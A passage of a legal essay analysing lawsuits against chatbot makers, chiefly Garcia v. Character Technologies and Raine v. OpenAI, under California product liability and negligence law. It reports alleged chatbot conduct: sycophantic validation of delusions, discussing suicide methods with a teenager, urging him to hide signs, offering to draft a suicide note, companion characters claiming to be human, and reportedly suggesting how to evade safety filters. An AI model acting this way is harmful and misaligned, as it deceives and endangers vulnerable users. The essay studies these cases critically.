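The case of Mathias Habib is much closer to the mushroom guide. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Under *Winter*, a philosophy book with the same ideas would not be a product. The family could reply that a chatbot, unlike a book, generates its replies in response to what a 15-year-old has just written. They could also argue that liability would not discourage an author, because a chatbot has none. That second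 argument is weaker than it looks, since a developer afraid of liability might remove a lot of useful information from its chatbot's replies.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first to face this problem with a companion chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She set out the facts as Megan Garcia alleged them, and no court has since tested them. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, at age 14, when the app was rated as suitable for ages 12 and over. He talked to many characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mainly to figures from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic and sexual.

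Garcia alleges that her son became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Days later he found it and told the character he loved that he could come home to her right then. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterward.

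Garcia's complaint challenges the app's design as well as these messages. Its characters stuttered, typed "Uhm", showed the dots that suggest someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia also objected that the company did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025).

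Conway acknowledged that courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, but she held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let claims against Google proceed.

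Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* predicts that plaintiffs will use the ruling against other kinds of software. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question has "remained open". Conway answered that question, but only in ruling on a motion to dismiss. In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for immediate appeal, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

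### Can a flaw in the words be a flaw in the design?

Conway's distinction works well for a missing age check, because a jury can decide whether an app should have asked for a user's age without reading any conversations. Sycophancy is much harder to classify. Users encounter it only in the chatbot's words, those words are what allegedly hurt them, and any fix would change what the chatbot writes. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction illusory. He argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, so the two categories are really one.

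Conway does not fully answer him. The harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's design, but the same is true of every sentence a chatbot produces. The dangerous advice in *Winter* also reached its readers only because a publisher printed and bound it. If that kind of link were enough, little would remain of the rule that ideas are not products.

A more workable test would be whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without objecting to a particular idea. Sycophancy can pass this test because the defect lies in how the reply depends on the user's message. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with a user who believes he is a prophet and also with one who thinks prophecy is nonsense. A developer can measure this by sending the same question with opposite opinions attached and checking whether the answer changes to match the opinion.

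OpenAI's handling of its April 2025 update supports this approach, because the company could undo the flattery without deciding which opinions ChatGPT should express. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, interprets *Garcia* similarly, as a ruling about defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards rather than about whether individual messages are expressive. On this reading, the chat logs would be evidence of how the developer had built the system.

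However, this only shows that a general tendency to flatter can be a design defect. Each plaintiff was injured by particular replies, and would still have to show that a less sycophantic model would have replied differently at the crucial moment. Some complaints allege something other than sycophancy. Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT raised the philosophical ideas unprompted, rather than agreeing with what he already believed. They could more easily argue that ChatGPT lacked a safeguard for recognizing a teenager in danger.

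### California's two tests

Even if a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff has to show that its design is defective. California's rules come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a loader accident, in which the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for users. This shift in the burden of proof helps plaintiffs considerably,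 whereas many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose minimum safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Most people don't know how a car's frame should deform in a particular kind of crash, so such technical disputes fall under the risk-benefit test. OpenAI could argue that training a language model is at least as technical. The plaintiffs could answer that jurors need to judge only the chatbot's replies, which anyone can read.

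### Excessive validation

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's parents rely on the consumer expectations test. It also describes an allegation that ChatGPT responded with praise when 23-year-old Zane Shamblin indicated that it was time to end his life. Jurors who believe this happened will hardly need expert testimony to conclude that an ordinary user expects something safer.

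Everyday flattery is a weaker basis for a claim. Most people expect a chatbot to be friendly, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic replies, so a developer could argue that its users got what they wanted. But the consumer expectations test in *Barker* concerns how safe people expect a product to be, and someone can enjoy flattery without expecting it to worsen a delusion.

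Under the risk-benefit test, the main dispute would probably be whether OpenAI could have built a less sycophantic model in time. In Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 showed much less delusion-linked behavior than GPT-4o did in the same conversations. This proves that a safer design became possible, but California jurors ask whether one was feasible when the company supplied the product. Feasibility is easy to show for the faulty update of April 2025, because OpenAI already had the previous version and restored it within days. Plaintiffs who used ChatGPT at other times need internal documents or expert evidence about what OpenAI could have done differently in training.

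An older version of a chatbot can also be useful evidence. The parents of a teenager who died of an overdose allege that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave their son more direct guidance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to claim that refusing was technically impossible. It could still argue that the refusals had a downside, because they also turned away people trying to make their drug use less dangerous.

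### A humanlike persona that remembers

A humanlike persona is hard to challenge under the consumer expectations test because it is usually obvious, and in a companion chatbot it is what the customer wanted. The plaintiff has a better case if the chatbot deceived someone about what it was. An ordinary parent would probably not expect an app rated for 12-year-olds to contain characters that insist they are human.

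Memory is less visible to users, who may like not having to repeat a medical history without realizing that the chatbot can also use old confessions to shape its later replies. The overdose complaint alleges that ChatGPT did this with the teenager's history of substance use. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 make a related accusation under consumer protection law. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependency.

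The risk-benefit test suits memory better, because memory is a separate feature that a developer can limit. The developer could turn memory off for minors, or stop the chatbot from using old messages about self-harm except to recognize danger. Limiting memory would still involve a trade-off, since a chatbot that can't use last week's suicidal message may misread a vague one today.

There is still little scientific evidence that these features cause harm. OpenAI has linked memory to sycophancy only in some cases, and Moore and colleagues' findings concern long conversations, not memory features. The shift in the burden of proof could therefore matter a great deal. Once a plaintiff had shown that memory contributed to an injury, OpenAI, which has far more data about memory than anyone else, would have to justify the feature.

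### No cut-off in a crisis

Raine's parents also allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage from their son. An ordinary consumer expects a machine with dangerous moving parts to have an emergency stop, and a plaintiff might argue that a chatbot should have one too. But what people expect when a user mentions suicide is less clear. Many would want the chatbot to give a crisis line number and keep talking, because a suicidal person might feel rejected again if it ended the conversation.

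The risk-benefit test can take account of users whom a cut-off would interrupt needlessly. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, and the user is in immediate danger in 10,000 of them. The developer could install a detector that ends a conversation and connects the user to a trained counselor. It would catch 80 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly interrupt 1 in every 1,000 of the others.

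The detector would correctly interrupt 8,000 users and wrongly interrupt about 100,000. Without it, 1 percent of the users in danger would be seriously injured, and the counselor reduces that risk by a quarter. Of the 100,000 people wrongly interrupted, 95,000 are merely annoyed. The other 5,000 were upset and finding the conversation helpful, and 1 in 1,000 of them is seriously injured because it ended. The monthly result is:

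- Injuries prevented: 8,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 20
- Injuries caused: 5,000 × 0.001 = 5
- Net injuries prevented: 20 − 5 = 15

The cut-off would cause about 6,700 wrongful interruptions for each net injury prevented. Most jurors would probably accept that, since an unnecessary interruption usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time. But the result depends heavily on how many of the 5,000 upset users are injured. If the rate were 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 1,000, the cut-off would cause as many injuries as it prevented.

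The developer could also set a higher threshold for the detector to interrupt a conversation. Suppose it then catches 60 percent of the dangerous conversations but wrongly interrupts only 1 in 10,000 of the others. It would prevent 6,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 15 injuries. It would also wrongly interrupt about 10,000 people, including 500 upset ones, and cause 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 injuries. On net, it would prevent 14.5 injuries, almost the same as before, with a tenth of the wrongful interruptions.

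A good lawyer for the plaintiffs would propose the more selective detector, because OpenAI would have far fewer objections to it. OpenAI might propose something even milder, such as offering a counselor without closing the conversation. Under *Barker*, a company has to show that the benefits of the design it sold outweighed the risks, given the available alternatives, but it does not have to choose the safest design imaginable.

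### Failure to warn

A product with a sensible design can still be defective if the maker doesn't warn people about its dangers. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that the maker knew about or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The plaintiff also has to show that the missing warning helped cause the harm. This kind of claim is attractive in chatbot cases because a company can add a warning without changing what the chatbot writes.

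Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known of its dangers, and Conway found that enough for the claim to continue. Goldman questioned whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app. A notice on the download page or a message to parents might have reached her, but a warning in the chat window probably would not have.

Parents cannot be the main audience for warnings in most of the early ChatGPT cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a summary from the plaintiffs' motion, in which only two of the first eight cases involve minors. The people who died were aged 16 to 48. Adults would have to read the warning themselves and take it seriously, perhaps while already delusional.

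The wording of a warning also matters. A notice saying "you are talking to an AI" may warn users about the wrong thing, since flattery worked just as well on participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who knew it came from an AI. A more useful warning would appear during a long conversation and tell users that the chatbot tends to agree with them and may become less reliable as the conversation goes on. No one has shown that even this warning would prevent serious harm. If warnings turn out not to work, plaintiffs will have weaker failure-to-warn claims but a stronger argument for a safer design.

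The date of each injury also matters. OpenAI publicly described the dangers of sycophancy in spring 2025 and published its estimates of users in crisis that October. The company would find it hard to argue that it could not have known of these risks when later injuries occurred. For earlier injuries, the plaintiffs need evidence of what OpenAI or outside researchers had already discovered.

### What the social media cases suggest

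The closest precedent for the ChatGPT cases is the litigation over Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Young users and their parents alleged that endless feeds, notifications and unpredictably timed rewards such as likes made children use the platforms compulsively. They proposed alternative designs that could apply to chatbots with few changes, including effective age checks, parental controls and default limits on session length.

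In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl decided that social media platforms were not products. She dismissed the product liability claims but allowed the claim for ordinary negligence to continue, along with one against Meta for fraudulent concealment. According to SCOCAblog, which disagrees with the decision, Kuhl reasoned that a platform is not tangible and that people use it in such different ways that neither of California's tests for defective design works well. She compared applying product liability to the platforms to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", and thought that negligence was flexible enough to deal with a new technology.

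In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that had harmed young users. The jury did not consider product liability because Kuhl had already removed it from the case. The verdict suggests that OpenAI could defeat the product claims and still be held liable for negligence.

Other judges have been more willing to use product law. In the parallel federal litigation, the judge declined to label whole platforms as products and considered their features one at a time. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over minors who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to resolve it on a demurrer. But in *Jacobs v. Meta*, another California court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". Judges have also disagreed about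 whether Uber's app is a product.

The federal judge's method would suit the claims about memory and cut-offs, because each concerns a distinct function that OpenAI could add, remove or limit. Sycophancy is harder to isolate because it results from the model's training as a whole. Kuhl's objection about varied use is stronger for ChatGPT than for Instagram, since one person may use ChatGPT to write code and another to talk about grief. SCOCAblog replies that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. That comparison is less convincing for a chatbot, because a chatbot does much of the user's task itself.

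A social media company can blame the people who posted harmful material, but ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. This makes it easier to connect the company to the harm. It also makes the case more like *Winter*, because a chatbot mostly supplies words.

Strict liability developed mainly to compensate people for bodily injury and property damage, so a judge may also hesitate to extend it to a living plaintiff whose only injury is a delusion or dependence on a chatbot. This objection would not defeat most of the first eight ChatGPT cases, because five of them concern deaths.

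### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

No ruling on a demurrer in the coordinated ChatGPT cases appears to have been published by early December 2026. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that at a July hearing the judge was still planning how to run the litigation, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to at least 50. Judge Schulman can disagree with both Conway and Kuhl because neither sits on a higher court.

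A rule of California procedure should help the plaintiffs when OpenAI files a demurrer. As Kuhl explained in her 2023 ruling, a defendant cannot use a demurrer to remove only part of a claim, so the whole claim survives if some of the alleged facts would support it. Schulman could therefore doubt that sycophancy is a design defect and still let the whole design claim proceed because of the missing cut-off. OpenAI would then have to challenge the sycophancy allegations separately or wait until a later stage. The rule would not help the plaintiffs if Schulman decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

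A federal judge might be the first to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a similar case pending in state court was not enough reason to pause or dismiss Emily Lyons's suit over a murder-suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the two cases could run at the same time. But Lyons's claims include defective design and failure to warn, so her case could produce a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product while Schulman is still organizing the state cases.

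## Did the company owe care, and did its conduct cause the harm?

If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims against OpenAI will fail, but the negligence claims can continue. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused harm, and that courts award money for that kind of harm.

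In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the oldest of the coordinated ChatGPT cases, both sides have put their version of events on record, but no court has decided which is true.

### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. The *First Amended Complaint*, by his parents' lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, describes what followed. By late fall he was telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and that the thought of suicide calmed him. Over the next few months, the family alleges, ChatGPT discussed methods with him, told him that he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to help write a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave one. He died on April 11, 2025, a few hours after his last exchange with ChatGPT.

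The family also alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline. The company's moderation software, which scores each message for how likely it is to contain material such as violence or self-harm, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. Even so, the family alleges, no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The software gave his last photograph, sent hours before he died, a score of zero for self-harm risk.

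Discovery should show whether OpenAI's software produced these scores while Adam was typing, or whether the family's lawyers got them later by running his chat logs through the same software. Only scores produced during the chats would prove that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger at the time. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, compared with Adam's 213. This is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks, since ChatGPT's total may include its attempts to send him to a crisis line.

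Finally, the family alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its written instructions on self-harm. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to give distressed users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

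The family's lawyers describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The 2024 version also instructed ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and the 2025 version still prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT wrote what the family alleges, it broke OpenAI's rules. The Raines may therefore find it easier to prove that OpenAI failed to make its model follow the rules than that OpenAI was careless in writing them.

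### OpenAI's answer

In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Metz, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*). OpenAI relies heavily on what Adam told ChatGPT. He wrote that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and they had ignored him. OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

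The company also argues that Adam misused its product. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI relied on its user agreement, which forbids minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. OpenAI says that he disguised his intentions in order to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

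### Did OpenAI owe Adam a duty?

California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people. Judges can make exceptions for whole categories of cases, using factors that the state's Supreme Court listed in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). They consider how foreseeable the harm is, how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct is, and how a duty would burden the defendant and affect the community. The judge in *Raine* would therefore consider whether chatbot companies in general should guard against encouraging suicide, and would leave the details of Adam's case to the jury.

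But American law does not usually require anyone to rescue a stranger. If the Raines claimed only that OpenAI saw a boy in danger and did nothing, they would need to show a special relationship, like the one between a hospital and its patient. If ChatGPT made the danger worse, the ordinary duty of care should apply even without such a relationship.

OpenAI's best precedent on the failure to help is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). After a 24-year-old man killed himself, his parents sued the pastors who had been counseling him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, even though they knew he was suicidal. Like those pastors, ChatGPT offers personal counsel without a license, so OpenAI can use *Nally* to argue that it had no duty to call Adam's parents.

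*Nally* helps OpenAI much less against the allegation that ChatGPT discussed methods and urged secrecy. That case concerned a failure to refer, so the court had no reason to decide whether a counselor may carelessly encourage a suicide. The Raines would be wise to build their case around what ChatGPT wrote and use the failure to intervene mainly as evidence of OpenAI's carelessness.

### Was OpenAI careless?

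Juries decide whether a company behaved reasonably, given what it knew or should have known at the time. Judge Learned Hand suggested a simple way to think about this in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Hand's formula assumes that the precaution would prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only a quarter of it, the right-hand side shrinks to a quarter as well.

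A moderation score of 90 percent means that the software is 90 percent confident that a message contains self-harm material, which could be a line from a novel. It does not measure P, the probability that the user will be hurt. One such score would not justify a drastic response, but twenty-three from the account of a 16-year-old who was using it late into the night are much stronger evidence of danger. Sending such an account to a trained reviewer would have cost OpenAI very little.

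The Raines' most useful evidence of carelessness comes from OpenAI. On August 26, 2025, the day they sued, the company wrote that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said it had learned this "over time", so the family needs to find out whether it knew before April. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but only 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with single prompts before releasing it. That is plausible, although the later test may have been harder in other ways.

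The family also alleges, citing press reports, that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's release forward to beat a Google event and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse requests because it already refused to reproduce copyrighted books. OpenAI could fairly answer that a request for a whole book is much easier to recognize than a suicidal teenager who gives another reason for asking.

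OpenAI can also defend its decision not to cut off users in crisis. The complaint cites an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and direct the user to a person or a crisis line. A chatbot could do both without ending the conversation. If experts disagree about the best response, a jury might well find the policy reasonable but still find OpenAI careless for releasing a model that discussed suicide methods with a minor.

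The standard of care also rises as a company learns more. Mathias Habib's conversations took place in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI acknowledged the problem with long conversations. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. According to Focal News, he later told it he wanted to schedule social media posts for after his death, and it allegedly helped.

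### Would a more careful chatbot have saved him?

In California, a defendant's carelessness must be a substantial factor in causing the harm, and it usually isn't one if the same harm would have happened anyway. The right comparison is between the ChatGPT that Adam used and one built with reasonable care, so the Raines do not have to prove that he would have been better off with no chatbot at all.

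They do have to prove that a more careful design would probably have made the difference, which is a higher bar than proving that it would have improved his chances. Suppose that 6 in every 100 teenagers in Adam's condition die when they use the careless design and 4 in 100 die when they use the careful one. The careless design then accounts for two of the six deaths. If R is the ratio of the two risks, here 1.5, the chance that the design caused any one of those deaths is

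(R − 1) / R = 0.5 / 1.5 = 33 percent.

A family with no other evidence would lose, even though the careless design caused two deaths per hundred teenagers. If the careful design cut deaths to 2 in 100, the careless design would triple the risk, the chance that it caused a given death would be 67 percent, and the family would win. The chance passes 50 percent only when the careless design more than doubles the risk. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1995 case about a drug for morning sickness.

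No study has measured R for any chatbot. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, calls causation a case-by-case question because many factors influence a suicide. The Raines can try to make up for the missing research with evidence about Adam. They have far more of it than most bereaved families because he wrote down so many of his thoughts.

The plaintiffs' best evidence on causation is probably the exchange about leaving a sign for someone to find. A careful chatbot would have encouraged him to let his family know. If the jury believes he would have told them and his parents would have acted, it can link one bad reply to his death in fairly few steps. The broader claim that months of validation deepened his despair may be true, but it is much harder to prove. OpenAI will point out that he had been suicidal for years, that by his own account other people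 had ignored him, and that he could have found similar information elsewhere.

Some of OpenAI's evidence helps both sides. Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have died anyway. But he described that history to ChatGPT, so it also makes the danger more foreseeable. The more than 100 referrals to crisis resources show that the safeguards were working some of the time, but also that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

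### The old rule about suicide

Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation, because a person who deliberately ends his own life is the real cause of his death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision lost his sanity and killed himself eight months later. The case never reached a jury, and the US Supreme Court held that the railroad would not be liable even if the collision had led to his insanity, as the plaintiffs alleged.

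Courts have since made several exceptions. A California appeals court set out two of them in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant can be liable if the injury caused an uncontrollable suicidal impulse in the victim. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable even if the victim could have resisted the impulse. Hospitals and jails can also be liable, because the people in their custody depend on them for protection.

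Another exception may matter more in the chatbot cases. If a defendant's conduct is careless because it might lead to someone's suicide, the suicide does not excuse the defendant. A psychiatric ward that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot avoid blame by arguing that he chose to die, because it was supposed to watch him to prevent that choice. If Schulman decides that OpenAI had a duty to protect users from encouragement to suicide, it would be odd for him to rule that a user's suicide ended the company's responsibility.

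OpenAI's strongest reply is that Adam was never its patient or in its custody. If the judge accepts this and applies the older rule, the Raines would have to prove that ChatGPT left their son unable to control the impulse to kill himself. His long history of suicidal thoughts would make that difficult.

Under either rule, much depends on how foreseeable the death was. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court found the death unforeseeable, noting that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and was not interacting with any particular listener. ChatGPT, by contrast, was replying to one boy who kept telling it that he was suicidal.

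OpenAI might object that only a machine received those messages. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know, and no human reviewer appears to have read Adam's conversations before he died. For negligence, though, the Raines need only show that OpenAI should have known, and a jury could reasonably expect a company that builds software to detect self-harm to use the results. They need evidence of actual knowledge mainly for punitive damages, which California juries can award for "conscious disregard" of other people's safety. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the rest of the case.

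### Misuse, shared fault and damages

OpenAI has the burden of proving its misuse defense. Futurism quotes the company's claim that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to his death. Of these, unforeseeable use matters most, because a company has to anticipate how people are likely to misuse what it sells. Many teenagers ignore terms of service, and people in distress often tell a chatbot about it.

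The terms of use are also a weak defense because OpenAI may have had the information it needed to enforce its own age rule while it continued to take money from the Raines' son. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had recorded his age and that he had been paying for a subscription since at least January 2025. The evidence that he evaded the safety filters is more useful to OpenAI, because it would help explain why the safeguards failed. That evidence would be much weaker if the chat logs showed that ChatGPT had suggested the evasion, as *The New York Times* reported in August 2025.

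California juries can divide the blame. A plaintiff who is partly at fault recovers less, however large his share, and a dead person's share reduces what his family receives. Suppose a jury awards $10 million, consisting of $2 million for financial losses and $8 million for losses such as the parents' loss of their son's company. It assigns 60 percent of the fault to OpenAI, 20 percent to the user and 20 percent to other people outside the case. OpenAI would owe:

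- Financial losses: $2 million × 80 percent = $1.6 million
- Other losses: $8 million × 60 percent = $4.8 million
- Total: $6.4 million

The two percentages differ because a California defendant may have to pay other wrongdoers' shares of the financial losses, but it pays only its own share of any other losses. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to point to the people who allegedly ignored Adam, although a jury may resent a company that blames a dead boy's family and friends.

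A jury would compare Adam with a reasonable 16-year-old and might assign him no fault. Many American courts do not let a hospital or jail blame a suicidal person for the act it was supposed to prevent. It is uncertain whether they would extend that rule to a chatbot company, which has much less control over its users.

Damage is the easiest element to prove when someone has died. The Raines seek compensation for their own loss and, on their son's behalf, for his suffering before his death. Plaintiffs who survived may have more trouble, since courts are cautious about awarding money for careless conduct that caused only emotional distress. Someone who lost a job or spent weeks in a hospital because of a delusion has a stronger claim than someone who only became dependent on a chatbot.

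### AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore can't argue that its model acted by itself because nobody at the company chose the harmful words.

The law does not make developers automatically liable, and they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame other people. OpenAI could not argue that "the model did it", but it could argue that no reasonable company would have predicted what the model did. These arguments are similar, so defense lawyers will probably rephrase the first as the second. Requiring the second argument still helps plaintiffs somewhat, because foreseeability depends on what the company tested and what it ignored, and plaintiffs can get evidence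 of both in discovery.

Adam died before AB 316 took effect, and it is unclear whether the law covers his case. California courts generally presume that a new law does not apply to past conduct, but they often make an exception for rules about trial procedure. In any case, OpenAI's reported defenses in *Raine* do not depend on the argument that AB 316 bars.

### Assisted suicide and manslaughter

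Some of the coordinated suits allege assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* calls the manslaughter allegations "charges", which is misleading because only a prosecutor can bring a criminal charge. A civil plaintiff can at most use a criminal law to show that the defendant's conduct was unlawful.

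The Raines rely on a California statute that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. They argue that a human who wrote the same messages as ChatGPT would face prosecution. They bring the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them seek the return of subscription fees and a court order changing how ChatGPT works, but not damages for their son's death.

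In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. But Carter knew what she was saying and to whom. California's statute requires a deliberate act, so the Raines would probably have to identify someone at OpenAI who intended to encourage suicide. Releasing a poorly tested model is far from showing that intent. Involuntary manslaughter does not require an intent to kill, so it fits a reckless company better, but it would give the family little that an ordinary negligence claim could not.

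### When a user harms someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate, represented by Emily Lyons, is suing OpenAI in federal court and alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI separately, through First County Bank, in the coordinated state cases.

In April 2026, Chief Judge Seeborg ruled only that the federal case need not wait for the state one. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's. A jury could blame Soelberg for a large part of his own death, but could not blame Adams for anything he typed. But because Adams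 never used ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that it owed her no duty.

California courts have held a company liable for encouraging someone who then hurt a stranger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because it had created the danger. Adams's estate can argue that ChatGPT also created a danger by reinforcing a paranoid man's suspicions about Adams, his mother, and this argument doesn't depend on any duty to warn her.

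A plaintiff who accuses a company of failing to warn usually has to show a special relationship, and the leading case involved a therapist. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

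California's legislature later narrowed this duty. A therapist is now liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Other states have their own rules, and in 1991 a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff*.

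OpenAI is in some ways better placed than a therapist to notice a threat, because it holds a complete, searchable record of the conversations. But it is much worse placed in other ways, because it has no clinician who has met the user, often does not know who the user is, and has no direct power except to close an account. Even if courts extended the *Tarasoff* duty to chatbots, Soelberg's alleged conversations would fit such a claim poorly. His belief that his mother was spying on him was a symptom of illness and perhaps a warning sign, but not a threat to kill her.

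### Stalking and two mass shootings

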